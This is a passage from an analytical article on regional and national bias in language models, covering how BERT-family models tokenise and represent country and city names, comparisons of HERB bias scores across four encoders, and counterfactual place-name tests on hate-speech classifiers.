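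A spokesperson for OpenAI's ChatGPT told Axios, for *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), that research using forced choices and older models doesn't reflect typical use or current behaviour. The point about forced choices is reasonable, since a user who asks an open question usually gets a hedged answer. The objection to older models is weaker because GPT-5.4, a much newer model, also chose very unevenly between Chinese regions.

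### Japan and the supposed Western tilt

When generative models could choose which place to name, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found a different pattern from the apparent preference for the West in these results. The researchers wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as which traditional dances exist, left the location blank and told the model to choose one. Eight models answered in 24 languages, and another model extracted the places they had named.

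Most answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Among the other countries, Japan came first in five models and tied with the United States in a sixth, while the United States led in two. The reported counts add up to about 13,300 references to Japan and 9,500 to the United States, but Japan dropped to third or fourth for politics and history.

A model can choose Japan as an example without rating Japanese people favorably, so this doesn't contradict the trait ratings. It does show that the countries a model mentions most often need not be Western. The format of the task also affects which countries models choose. *DiSCo* (2026) made six models choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user, and the UK and US together received about 35% of the choices, about twice what they would have received if every culture were chosen equally often.

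### What carries over to masked models

None of these studies tested BERT or its relatives, so their evidence about those models is indirect. Masked models also learn from text in which rich and poor places appear in different contexts, and could acquire similar associations between wealth and ability. The results from China suggest that the divide UnQover found between Western and non-Western countries may partly be a divide between rich and poor ones. But the association isn't inevitable, since most of the models in Libovický's study encoded countries' wealth without linking it to job prestige.

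A masked model cannot refuse a comparison, however objectionable, and will assign a probability to "People in Chad are clever". Researchers also cannot assume that a generative model's preferences were already present after pre-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found clear signs of the preference for Japan only after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. *Location Not Found* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training and found that the training made them default to the United States more often, but tended to reduce the imbalance between other regions. It also made them list more answers per question, which gave the United States more chances to appear.

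The probability-based version of Manvi and colleagues' ratings is the part of this work closest to a test of BERT, since it doesn't depend on the model's final answer. Researchers could score sentences about the same five traits with BERT, correct for the probability of each place name, and compare the rankings with infant survival.

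## How often a place is written about and how its name is split

A language model learns about a country mainly from sentences that mention it, and some countries are mentioned far more often than others. Zhou and colleagues estimated how often each country appears in BERT's training text, using a 2020 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books. They found about 505,000 mentions of India and about 13,000 of Uzbekistan. Across all countries, the correlation between mentions and gross domestic product (GDP) was 0.82.

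GDP here is the size of a whole economy, not income per person. Iceland is much richer per person than Uganda, but their economies are similar in size, and so are their counts, at about 32,000 mentions for Iceland and 34,000 for Uganda. The counts also include other uses of the same word. Chad has more mentions than Qatar, whose economy is 16 times larger, probably in part because Chad is also a man's name. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) left out Chad, Jordan and a few other names in an earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, because these names have other uses.

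Newer datasets also cover countries unevenly. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined four large collections of image captions and found that the United States accounted for 14% to 21% of the captions with an identifiable country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compared such captions with real-world statistics and found that the United States was consistently overrepresented, while Haiti, Zimbabwe and Cambodia were often underrepresented.

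### Which names get their own token

BERT's vocabulary comes from a method called WordPiece. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces into a new one until the vocabulary is full. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, give the rule for choosing the next pair, a and b. WordPiece joins the pair with the highest value of

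count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

A pair scores well if it is frequent, but also if its pieces rarely occur apart. This may explain why BERT splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra". If most occurrences of "orra" come from "Andorra", then count(ab) and count(b) nearly cancel, which leaves a score of about 1/count("And"). That score is tiny because "And" begins many English sentences.

Of the 193 United Nations members, 134 have a name that is a single token in BERT. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' averages for names of different lengths.

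| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average mentions | Average GDP (billion US dollars) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 | Uzbekistan |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 | Comoros |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 | Grenada |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 | Eswatini |

The second row has the highest GDP because it includes the United States. BERT tokens never contain spaces, so even a very common two-word name needs two tokens. Partly for this reason, frequency explains only 38% of the variation in the number of tokens. According to the fitted line, a country mentioned ten times as often has about 1.3 fewer tokens in its name.

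The differences are larger for cities. In their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues looked in BERT's vocabulary for every city with more than 100,000 people and found 39% of those in North America and 27% of those in Europe. They report less than 6% for all other continents, but this can't be right for Oceania, since their 2022 paper reports 75% there and Decoupes and colleagues found 60%. Oceania has only 20 to 30 such cities, presumably most of them in Australia and New Zealand.

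A large city in an English-speaking country does not always have its own token. Nigeria has the fourth-largest number of English speakers in the world, but BERT's vocabulary includes only two of the country's 92 large cities, compared with 46 of the United Kingdom's 67.

### What splitting changes

BERT splits "Andorra" into two tokens, "And" and "orra", and computes a vector for each. To get a single vector for the country, researchers usually average the two. Averaging makes the vector shorter because the token vectors point in different directions and partly cancel. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Among country names, the correlation between the number of tokens and the length of the averaged vector was −0.92.

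Averaging also makes split names look more alike, because it preserves what BERT's vectors have in common and shrinks what is peculiar to each piece. Zhou and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.668 among split names and 0.628 among single-token names. When they represented each split name by its first piece alone, split names became the less similar group, at 0.589 compared with 0.625 for single-token names. How similar Andorra and Grenada appear in BERT therefore depends partly on how the researcher represents split names.

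Splitting a name can also make it harder to predict, independently of its frequency. This is hard to show because split names are usually rare too. Lesci and colleagues compared words that only just made it into a vocabulary with words that only just missed it. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the two groups should be similar in other respects. Having its own token made a word about 12 times as probable on average in small models with a WordPiece vocabulary, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters. These models predict the next word and can still produce a split word piece by piece, whereas BERT cannot fill its single blank with a split name.

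Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found evidence that newer models also associate different traits with names they split. They paired first names such as "Emily", a single token, with names such as "Emilee", which models split. The names in each pair were similar in length, frequency in Florida's voter records and the demographic group they suggest. They then measured the probabilities that three models gave, at an intermediate stage of processing, to adjectives relevant to hiring, lending and two other tasks. These probabilities differed systematically between the two kinds of names. Voter records are an imperfect guide to training text, so "Emily" may still have appeared there more often than "Emilee". Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting alone caused the difference.

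The same uncertainty applies to places. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the coordinates of about 48,000 towns and cities. Its errors tended to be larger for names that break into shorter pieces. The researchers suspect this is because names that are rare in the training text are both split more and located less accurately.

### Recovering a masked country

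To test how well BERT predicts country names, Zhou and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences about each of the 134 countries whose names are a single token and masked the name. BERT recovered 42% of the names of countries that are mentioned often and 26% of the names of those mentioned rarely. They describe these groups in the text as the top and bottom quarters by frequency, but the full results table sorts countries by GDP. Frequency and GDP have a correlation of 0.82, so the two orders should be similar.

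| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Highest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% |

RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, but its gap between the highest and lowest quarters is wider, at 25 points compared with BERT's 16. More text does not help much if it is just as uneven. Part of the gap may come from RoBERTa's different vocabulary, which may split names that BERT keeps whole.

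BERT also predicted some countries far more often than others. The ten it predicted most made up 25% of its answers and the ten it predicted least made up 2%. If it had predicted every country equally often, each group would have made up about 7.5%.

This gap may come from how often countries appear in text rather than from ignorance about the rarer ones. The test includes every country equally often, but ordinary text does not. If a sentence fits France and Haiti equally well, "France" is the better guess because far more sentences are about France, so even a model with perfect knowledge of both countries would do worse on Haiti in this test. The gap still matters in practice, because a system that has to fill in or rank country names will miss Haiti more often.

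Direct factual questions are less open to this objection. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that current models, when asked in English, answered about half of the questions correctly for the United States and the United Kingdom, but their score for Nigeria was 30 percentage points lower. The scores for the United States and the United Kingdom were within one point of each other, although the United States is much more prominent online. Extra coverage may make little difference once a country is well covered.

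### How distinct the countries are

A model may have a single token for a country's name and still represent it in almost the same way as other countries. To test this, Zhou and colleagues averaged BERT's last four layers to get a vector for each country. They included only countries with single-token names, so the results do not depend on how the pieces of split names are combined. France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

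This contrast makes the effect look larger than it is, because it counts countries above a fixed threshold, and a small shift in similarity can move many of them across it. The average similarity was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of countries and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. Frequency explains only 8% of the variance in how similar a country is to the others, and the correlation with GDP is −0.28. In the fitted line, a tenfold increase in mentions is associated with a drop of 0.014 in a country's average similarity.

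The counts also vary between studies. In the 2021 paper, France was close to 12 countries instead of 21. The United States was close to only one, but Spain was close to 25, slightly more than Peru's 23. Richer countries tend to be more distinct, but there are many exceptions.

To test whether the effect of frequency arises because writers discuss France in more varied settings than Haiti, Zhou and colleagues put every name into the same 20 sentences, such as "The geography of [country] is fascinating." Frequency still explained 9% of the variance, so differences between the test sentences are not the cause.

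The 2021 paper offers another explanation. BERT gives a name a slightly different vector in each sentence, so each name corresponds to a cloud of points. The researchers measured the radius of the smallest sphere around each cloud and found that it was about 15% smaller for African countries than for North American ones. It was still 13% smaller when the names appeared in identical sentences. The vectors of frequent words seem to carry more information about the surrounding sentence. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify which sentence a word's vector came from, it made errors for 4.5% of words with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but for less than 0.07% of those with more than 100,000. BERT's vector for "Haiti" may therefore depend less than its vector for "France" on whether the sentence is about music or an election.

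### Four indicators by continent

Decoupes and colleagues tested ten models, including five encoders, with four indicators. They checked which large cities are in each model's vocabulary, whether the model can name a given city's country, and whether distances between city vectors match distances on the map. They also looked for places whose vectors are unexpectedly far from those of the rest of the world. The table shows the results of the first three indicators for BERT and RoBERTa.

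| Indicator | Model | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cities in vocabulary | BERT | 34% | 5% | 23% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| | RoBERTa | 27% | 2% | 9% | 3% | 3% | 37% |
| Country named from its capital | BERT | 35% | 79% | 74% | 56% | 75% | 17% |
| | RoBERTa | 16% | 57% | 60% | 19% | 55% | 4% |
| Country named from a large city | BERT | 21% | 33% | 37% | 19% | 53% | 33% |
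| | RoBERTa | 16% | 25% | 32% | 12% | 37% | 37% |
| Match with the map (R²) | BERT | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Decoupes and colleagues conclude that encoders perform worse for countries underrepresented in the training text. The results for Africa fit this conclusion. Few African cities are in the vocabulary, and both models correctly name a large city's country less often there than on any other continent. But Asia has just as few cities in the vocabulary, and BERT does better there than anywhere else. Many of Asia's large cities are in China and India, whose names are common single tokens, so the country's name may matter more than the city's.

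North America's low scores are also puzzling. Decoupes and colleagues point out that many American cities share a name with a European one, such as Paris or Athens. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text-generating model LLaMa 2 was given the same ambiguous names and got 72% right. Another likely cause is that the encoders could fill the blank with only one token, and "United States" takes two. The same limit would affect many island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific, whose capitals count as much as Paris or Beijing in the second test.

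Multilingual BERT has more than twice as many African and South American cities in its vocabulary as BERT, and it named slightly more African countries from their capitals (61%). With large cities, however, it scored only 25% worldwide, compared with BERT's 40%.

### Whether the vectors match the map

All the R² values in the table are low, so the distance between two cities' vectors is a poor guide to the distance between the cities. The vectors contain more geographic information than this suggests, but extracting it takes a trained model. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained simple models to predict a city's coordinates from its vector. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is often accurate enough to identify the continent but not the country. Vectors for cities in the same country were only slightly more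 similar than vectors for cities in different countries, with average similarities of 0.83 versus 0.77 for BERT and 0.92 versus 0.89 for RoBERTa.

Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did at least as well as BERT at predicting cities' coordinates. This is some evidence that the information comes from simple patterns of words occurring together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while places further west have vectors closer to those of the names of American universities. A model can therefore encode longitude to some extent without representing the Earth's surface.

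The fourth indicator led Decoupes and colleagues to conclude that African and Eastern European places are unusually isolated and Oceania is unusually close to everywhere else. They calculate

GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo)

where D_sem is one minus the cosine similarity and D_geo is the distance on the map, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high value means that a place's vector is further from those of other cities than its location would suggest.

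The formula seems to produce much of this pattern. If RoBERTa's similarities between cities are mostly around 0.9, as Liétard and colleagues found, then 1 + D_sem is about 1.1 for almost every city. The index then depends mainly on D_geo, which is large for Australia and small for centrally located Europe whatever the model has learned. Europe has the highest average in all eight models for which Decoupes and colleagues report the index, and Oceania's average is always about 0.8 times Europe's. Such close agreement between very different models is hard to explain except by the geographic distances, which are the same for every model.

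The vectors on their own are better evidence of isolation. Before any adjustment for geography, BERT's vectors for cities in Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mauritania were among the furthest from those of the world's most populous cities. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that rarely mentioned countries are closer to the others, but they compared single-token country names, whereas BERT splits the names of about 95% of large African cities. Vectors averaged from several pieces may resemble each other and still be far from those of whole-token names such as London, though this is a guess that neither study tests.

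### When similarity is a fault and when distance is

Zhou and colleagues consider it harmful for a model to represent poor countries as more alike than rich ones, and compare this to journalism that treats Africa as a single place. Li and colleagues, by contrast, count distance between countries as bias. At first sight, making Haiti more distinct would reduce the harm that Zhou and colleagues describe but worsen the bias score that Li and colleagues use.

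But the two teams measure distances between different things. Zhou and colleagues compare BERT's internal vectors for the names, which can reflect anything the model has learned about a country, including its location, languages, food and history. HERB's descriptive vectors cover only the traits and occupations of the people who live there. A model could do well on both measures if it had very different internal vectors for Kenya and Ghana but assigned the same probability to "People in Kenya are honest" and "People in Ghana are honest".

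The right reading depends on whether any fact justifies the difference. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between tests based on facts and tests based on values. Kenya and Ghana have different capitals, neighbours and histories, so a model that confuses them is wrong. A search system that returned everything with a similarity above 0.7 would also return many more irrelevant countries for Haiti than for France. In both cases the fault is too much similarity. No comparable fact makes Kenyans more honest than Ghanaians, so HERB's reading is better for honesty. The occupations on HERB's list are less clear, since countries differ in how many nurses or architects they have, and some distance on those words could be accurate.

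Each measure can still give a good score to a prejudiced model. English BERT's strong association between Somalia and pirates, for example, probably helps to distinguish Somalia from Kenya, but few people would call that a better representation of Somalis. HERB, by contrast, misses a stereotype that covers a whole continent. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls this kind of uniformity homogeneity bias and cites evidence of it in text-generating models. It describes research in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people included references to kung fu, and comparisons in which models described subordinate groups more uniformly than dominant ones.

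The two kinds of distance are not fully independent in practice, because HERB does not correct for how easily the model recovers each country's name. Improving how the model represents a rare or split name might therefore lower the HERB score without reducing any prejudice.

If BERT's tendency to conflate poorer countries carried over to traits, the descriptive vectors of African countries should be closer together than those of European ones. The corrected HERB figures for BERT show no sign of this, with an average distance of 0.036 in Africa and 0.032 in Europe. They don't rule it out, because they are approximate and frequency has only a small effect on similarity. A better test would compare the two distances for each pair of countries, using the same model and correcting the likelihoods for the probability of the name.

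## Why BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and BART score differently

HERB gives each model one overall score, ranging from 0.57 for BART to 3.30 for ALBERT. The table lists these scores alongside the flat scores and the main differences between the models.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokeniser | Training tasks | HERB score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base, version 2 | 12 million | Books, Wikipedia | SentencePiece, 30,000 tokens | Masked words, order of two passages | 3.30 | 0.074 |
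| RoBERTa base | 125 million | Books, Wikipedia, news, web pages | Byte-pair encoding, 50,000 tokens | Masked words | 3.23 | 0.100 |
| BERT base | 110 million | Books, Wikipedia | WordPiece, 30,000 tokens | Masked words, whether one passage follows another | 2.32 | 0.045 |
| BART base | 140 million | Same as RoBERTa, according to the HERB paper | Byte-pair encoding, 50,000 tokens | Rebuilding damaged text | 0.57 | 0.019 |

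ALBERT's HERB score is only 2% higher than RoBERTa's, while RoBERTa's flat score is a third higher than ALBERT's, so it is unclear which is more biased. Both score higher than BERT on both measures, and BERT scores higher than BART. This part of the ranking is fairly robust to the choice of formula, since the overall HERB score depends almost entirely on six continent names, while the flat score covers all the places.

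Explaining the ranking is much harder, because any two of these models differ in several ways at once.

### Training text and size

Li and colleagues conclude that neither the training text nor the number of parameters is a main factor in the different scores. On training text, they point out that RoBERTa and BART were trained on the same text but have very different scores, and that the same is true of BERT and ALBERT.

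The models in each pair may have been trained on different text. Lewis and colleagues report using RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes of training text only for the large version of BART, and they used books and Wikipedia for their experiments with base-size models. HERB tested the base version of BART. Google trained version 2 of ALBERT for longer than version 1 and on additional text.

Even if both pairs share their text, it follows only that something besides text affects the score. Measuring the effect of text requires two models that differ only in their training text. BERT and RoBERTa come closest, as they have the same architecture. RoBERTa scores 39% higher than BERT on HERB and more than twice as high on the flat score, so its extra news and web pages may well affect its scores. But RoBERTa also has a different tokeniser, a longer training run and no second training task. Its developers trained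 one version for comparison on roughly the text that BERT used, and a HERB score for that version would remove much of the uncertainty.

Model size clearly doesn't determine the ranking. RoBERTa and BART have about the same number of parameters, yet RoBERTa's score is 5.6 times BART's. ALBERT has the highest HERB score with about a tenth as many parameters as the others. But this comparison can't reveal much about the effect of size, because three of the four models fall within a narrow range of 110 to 140 million parameters.

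Comparing the base and large versions of one model is a better test, because they share their text, tokeniser and training tasks. UnQover, the test based on questions without an answer, includes such pairs. Li, Khot and colleagues found that large question-answering models were usually more biased than the base versions, and the exceptions they list concern gender and religion rather than nationality. However, they don't correct for a model's general confidence. In their gender test, BERT large gave the two people in a passage an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for BERT base. When both scores are higher, the gap between them can also be larger. Li, Khot and colleagues treat the more confident model as more biased. This is reasonable if the concern is what the model outputs, but it makes the result harder to interpret as evidence of stronger stereotypes.

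### What 39 models reveal

*A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023; a different Zhou from the one who studied country names) looks for statistical patterns across 39 masked language models. It measures how often each model prefers the stereotypical sentence in the pairs from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Most of the pairs concern race, gender or profession, and only a small share concern nationality.

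They described each model by 30 features, such as its size and tokeniser, and trained a predictor to estimate the bias score from these features. They then removed one group of features at a time. The table shows R² for the 19 English models trained on general text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means worse.

| Features removed | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
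|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Model size | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Training text | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Tokeniser | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Training tasks | −1.01 | −1.30 |

Removing the training text features makes almost no difference, but this does not necessarily support Li and colleagues, because the features overlap. The models in this group that use byte-pair encoding are all relatives of RoBERTa and were trained on its larger collection, while the others were trained on books and Wikipedia. The tokeniser therefore identifies which text a model was trained on, so removing the text features takes away no information. For the same reason, the tokeniser's apparent importance may be due to the text.

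The result for training tasks has a different problem, which is that the list of features is wrong for two ALBERT models. All ALBERT models were trained to put passages in order, but only the two larger ones are listed with that task. The two smaller ones, which include the version HERB tested, are listed with BERT's task of predicting whether one passage follows another. With only 19 models, two wrong entries in the most important category could change the result considerably.

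Whether larger models appear more biased depends on which models are averaged. In the main comparison, models with more than 300 million parameters scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 59.1% of CrowS-Pairs, compared with 54.9% for those under 100 million. But these figures average only the five highest-scoring models in each category. There were 12 large models to choose from and only six small ones, so the top five large models would have a higher average even if size made no difference. When Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala averaged all the models, the large ones scored slightly lower than the small ones, at 53.6% and 54.4%.

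The type of tokeniser also appears to make little difference. Average CrowS-Pairs scores for models using byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and SentencePiece all lie between 53.5% and 53.9%. In HERB, RoBERTa ranks near the top and BART at the bottom, although both use byte-pair encoding.

A tokeniser could still influence HERB through individual names. The overall score compares six continents in 15 pairs, and each continent appears in five. If one tokeniser splits "Oceania" and another keeps it whole, the difference affects a third of the comparisons. Capital letters may matter too, because whether a model distinguishes them was the most useful feature for predicting its StereoSet score. Li and colleagues list their model only as BERT base, which has one version that keeps capitals and one that doesn't.

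### ALBERT's shared layers

ALBERT's 12 layers share one set of parameters, and it stores each token as 128 numbers instead of BERT's 768. Comparing the two models' scores can't isolate the effect of these differences, because the models also differ in their second training task and tokeniser, and probably in how much text they were trained on.

A smaller model might have less room to store facts about individual places, and so recover some names less reliably than others. HERB would count the resulting differences as bias. The available evidence neither supports nor rules out this explanation. Kaneko and Bollegala gave models complete sentences and tested how many of the visible tokens they recovered, with these results:

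| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| ALBERT large | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| RoBERTa large | 99.5% | 98.9% |

ALBERT did better than BERT on one dataset and worse on the other. RoBERTa recovered nearly everything, yet its HERB score is close to ALBERT's. If poor recovery does raise ALBERT's score, something else must explain RoBERTa's.

The original ALBERT experiments compared versions with and without shared parameters on ordinary language tasks. Scoring those versions with HERB would directly test whether sharing parameters affects the scores.

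### BART and the order of sentences

Li and colleagues suggest that BART scores low because its training involves reasoning about whole sentences. They cite "sentence rotation and document rotation" and argue that such training teaches BART how sentences relate to one another. They believe the other models learn only the context within a sentence and distort it into regional bias.

The description of BART's training is partly wrong. Besides shuffling a text's sentences, Lewis and colleagues tested document rotation, not sentence rotation. Document rotation picks a random token and moves everything before it to the end, which trains the model to identify where the document started. It worked badly by itself, with a base-size model scoring 77.2 on the SQuAD question-answering test, compared with 90.4 for one trained with masked tokens. For the large BART, Lewis and colleagues combined sentence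 shuffling with text infilling, which replaces a span of words with one mask symbol, and left rotation out.

They do not give a separate recipe for the base model they later released. The model card, Hugging Face's *BART (base-sized model)*, doesn't give one either. Hugging Face's staff wrote it, and it describes the training only in general terms. The base model probably had the same recipe as the large one, in which case document rotation can't explain its score.

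Sentence shuffling remains a possible cause, but ALBERT's score counts against it. Of the other three models, ALBERT has the training task most similar to shuffling, which is deciding whether two passages are in the right order. If learning about order reduced regional bias, ALBERT should have a low score, but it has the highest. BERT and RoBERTa fit the explanation better, since BERT has a task involving two passages and RoBERTa has none.

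Shuffling also seems to have changed BART little. Adding it to text infilling left the SQuAD score at 90.8 and moved accuracy on a test of logical inference from 84.0% to 83.8%. The main gain was in predicting summaries of news articles. It would be surprising if a change with such small effects elsewhere cut regional bias to a quarter of BERT's level. Lewis and colleagues trained separate base-size models on identical data, one for each kind of damage, so HERB scores for those models could settle whether shuffling reduces the bias.

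### BART and copying

BART's low score may instead come from how HERB computes likelihoods. HERB gives the model a complete sentence and measures how well it reproduces each token, which is very close to BART's training task.

BART is trained to reproduce the whole original document, and the large version had only 30% of the tokens masked, so most of the words it must produce are already in its input. BERT predicts only 15% of positions, and when one of these shows a word instead of a mask, that word is as likely to be random as correct. This training gives BERT little practice at copying and somewhat discourages it from relying on the words it sees. In BART's training, a visible word may be out of place but always comes from the original. BART could therefore learn to copy almost anything, including "People in Norway are treacherous", with nearly the same confidence.

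This explanation is an inference. The HERB paper does not test it, and neither does Kaneko and Bollegala's study, which did not include BART. Good copying alone would also not be enough to lower the score. HERB scales each place's vector to length one, so the score falls only if the likelihoods vary less relative to their average size.

In the earlier invented example, the scores of Norway and Peru differed by 0.01 on two of the three words, and their vectors were 0.129 apart. Suppose another model gives −0.060, −0.060 and −0.061 for Norway and −0.061, −0.060 and −0.060 for Peru. The average score is much the same, but the vectors are only 0.014 apart. BART would need to resemble this second model, with most of its uncertainty coming from something common to all the sentences, such as how to begin.

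RoBERTa recovers about 99% of visible tokens but still has a high HERB score, so copying tokens well is not enough to produce a low score. When a model is almost certain of most tokens, a few difficult ones can dominate the average, and the difficult tokens may differ from place to place.

HERB's own results also suggest that BART doesn't copy everything with equal confidence. C_z, the version weighted by the likelihoods of the names alone, gives BART an overall score 51% higher than the main version does, but barely changes the other models' scores. The main version weights the continents almost equally, so this increase is possible only if BART reproduces some continent names with much higher probability than others. The printed formula implies that BART must give at least one name an average probability per token of about 0.81 or less, though this calculation is not in the paper. A lone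 place name is an unusual input for a model trained on documents, and BART may copy full sentences more evenly.

Examining the likelihoods would help show which explanation is right. If BART's scores for "People in Norway are honest" and similar sentences hardly change with the place or the trait, its low HERB score is weak evidence that it lacks prejudice. Another test is whether BART distinguishes between sentences when the place name is masked, since it can't copy the name then.

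### RoBERTa and BERT in other tests

RoBERTa also showed more bias than BERT in two tests with different methods. In UnQover, RoBERTa's question-answering models had stronger nationality preferences than BERT's. RoBERTa's higher general confidence could again explain part of this, since in the gender test RoBERTa base gave the two candidates an average score of 0.49, against 0.38 for BERT base. UnQover did not include ALBERT or BART.

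Kaneko and Bollegala's results for the nationality pairs in CrowS-Pairs are closer to HERB because one of their measures is the unmasked likelihood that HERB uses. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotypical sentence, where 50% means no preference.

| Model | Masked score | Unmasked score | Unmasked, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 59.8% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
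| ALBERT large | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 66.7% | 58.5% | 61.6% |

RoBERTa scores highest in every column, but there are only 159 pairs, and its lead over BERT on the unmasked score comes from six of them. The comparison is also between a large RoBERTa and a base BERT, so it mixes the effect of size with the models' other differences.

The three tests' agreement on RoBERTa and BERT still has some value, because they use different sentences and only HERB ignores which group the stereotype is about. The tests agree much less on ALBERT, which is closer to BERT than to RoBERTa on the unmasked score but level with RoBERTa on HERB.

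### How much is chance

HERB uses one trained copy, or checkpoint, of each model. A number called the seed determines the random parameters that training starts from and the random order of the training texts. A second BERT trained the same way with another seed would have different parameters and might have different biases.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT base that differed only in their random seeds. They used each copy in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the system's errors correlated with the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy on the same sentences barely varied, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points. Two copies of BERT can thus be about equally accurate at a task and have very different gender biases.

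Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, used the gap-filling predictions themselves to measure how much more probable "he" was than "she" in sentences about 923 professions. They tested five of these copies, and the scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.6 between copies. The scores also kept shifting late in training, long after the model had stopped getting noticeably better at predicting words, so the result can depend on when the developers stop training.

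Neither study tested places, so the size of the effect on HERB is unknown. An average over 672 sentences should be steadier than the score for one profession, but the correlation in the pronoun test also summarized many sentences, and it varied widely. The 2% gap between ALBERT and RoBERTa is almost certainly too small to mean anything. The 39% gap between BERT and RoBERTa may or may not hold with other seeds. BART scores so much lower, for every continent and on both measures, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

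Averaging over several copies would help. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studied cognitive biases in text-generating models, fine-tuned each model with three seeds. Bias scores were near zero for some seeds and much higher for others, but the averages correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned models. The 25 copies of BERT are public, so anyone could run HERB on all of them to find out how large a difference between two models has to be before it is worth explaining.

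### Newer encoders

HERB, UnQover and the study of 39 models all came out before ModernBERT, so their rankings don't include it. Its position can't be predicted from them either, because ModernBERT differs from BERT in its training text, tokeniser, architecture and training tasks, and the older results don't establish which of these raises or lowers a score. A single HERB score for ModernBERT would have the same weakness as the existing four. It would be more useful to compare versions of a newer encoder that differ in only one respect, such as the training text, with several seeds for each.

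## How place names change the decisions of classifiers

To find out whether a place affects a classifier's decision, researchers change only the place in a text and run both versions through the classifier. This is called a counterfactual test. If p(x) is the probability of "hate" for a post x, the effect of replacing Ireland with Uganda is

p(x with "Uganda") − p(x with "Ireland")

If the average change in score over many posts is above zero, mentioning Uganda makes a "hate" verdict more likely. Researchers can also count the posts whose label changes, which is closer to what users experience, because a rise in score from 0.20 to 0.30 has no effect on a website that only removes posts above 0.50.

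The test doesn't require anyone to label the texts, but it assumes that the swap leaves the right answer unchanged. This is reasonable for "I had lunch in Ireland" but not for "Russia invaded Ukraine". The test also works on systems whose inner workings are secret. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used it to audit commercial moderation services. On average, the services gave "Being Muslim is fun" a toxicity score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. But they gave "Being Asian is fun" 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33, so the minority group does not always get the worse score.

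### Adding a country to a post

Li and colleagues tested two publicly available classifiers, one for IMDB film reviews and one for hatespeech18, a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum. They added "The cast is from [region]" to the reviews and "I am from [region]" to the posts, once for every country on their list. Accuracy barely changed on the reviews, from 0.9280 to 0.9270, but fell from 0.8808 to 0.8426 on the posts.

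The test has only 478 posts, so this fall amounts to about 18 extra errors per country. The table shows how many posts became more or less likely to be classified as hate. The last column combines these counts with the reported average sizes of the rises and falls.

| Country | Posts with a higher probability of hate | Posts with a lower probability | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
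| Ireland | 48 | 430 | −3.4 |
| Mexico | 228 | 250 | −0.3 |
| Syria | 299 | 179 | +0.7 |
| Uganda | 327 | 151 | +2.0 |

For the film reviews, the same calculation gives changes of 0.6 points or less for all four countries.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in accuracy is due to regional bias, because Li and colleagues did not test a neutral prefix, such as "I am new here". Any extra sentence changes the text being classified, and a polite introduction may make a hateful post look milder. The differences between countries are better evidence of bias. The posts for Ireland and Uganda differ only in the name of the country, yet their average probability of hate differs by 5.4 points.

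This gap could come from fine-tuning rather than pre-training. On a white supremacist forum, posts that mention African countries are probably hateful more often than posts that mention Ireland, and a classifier could learn that pattern.

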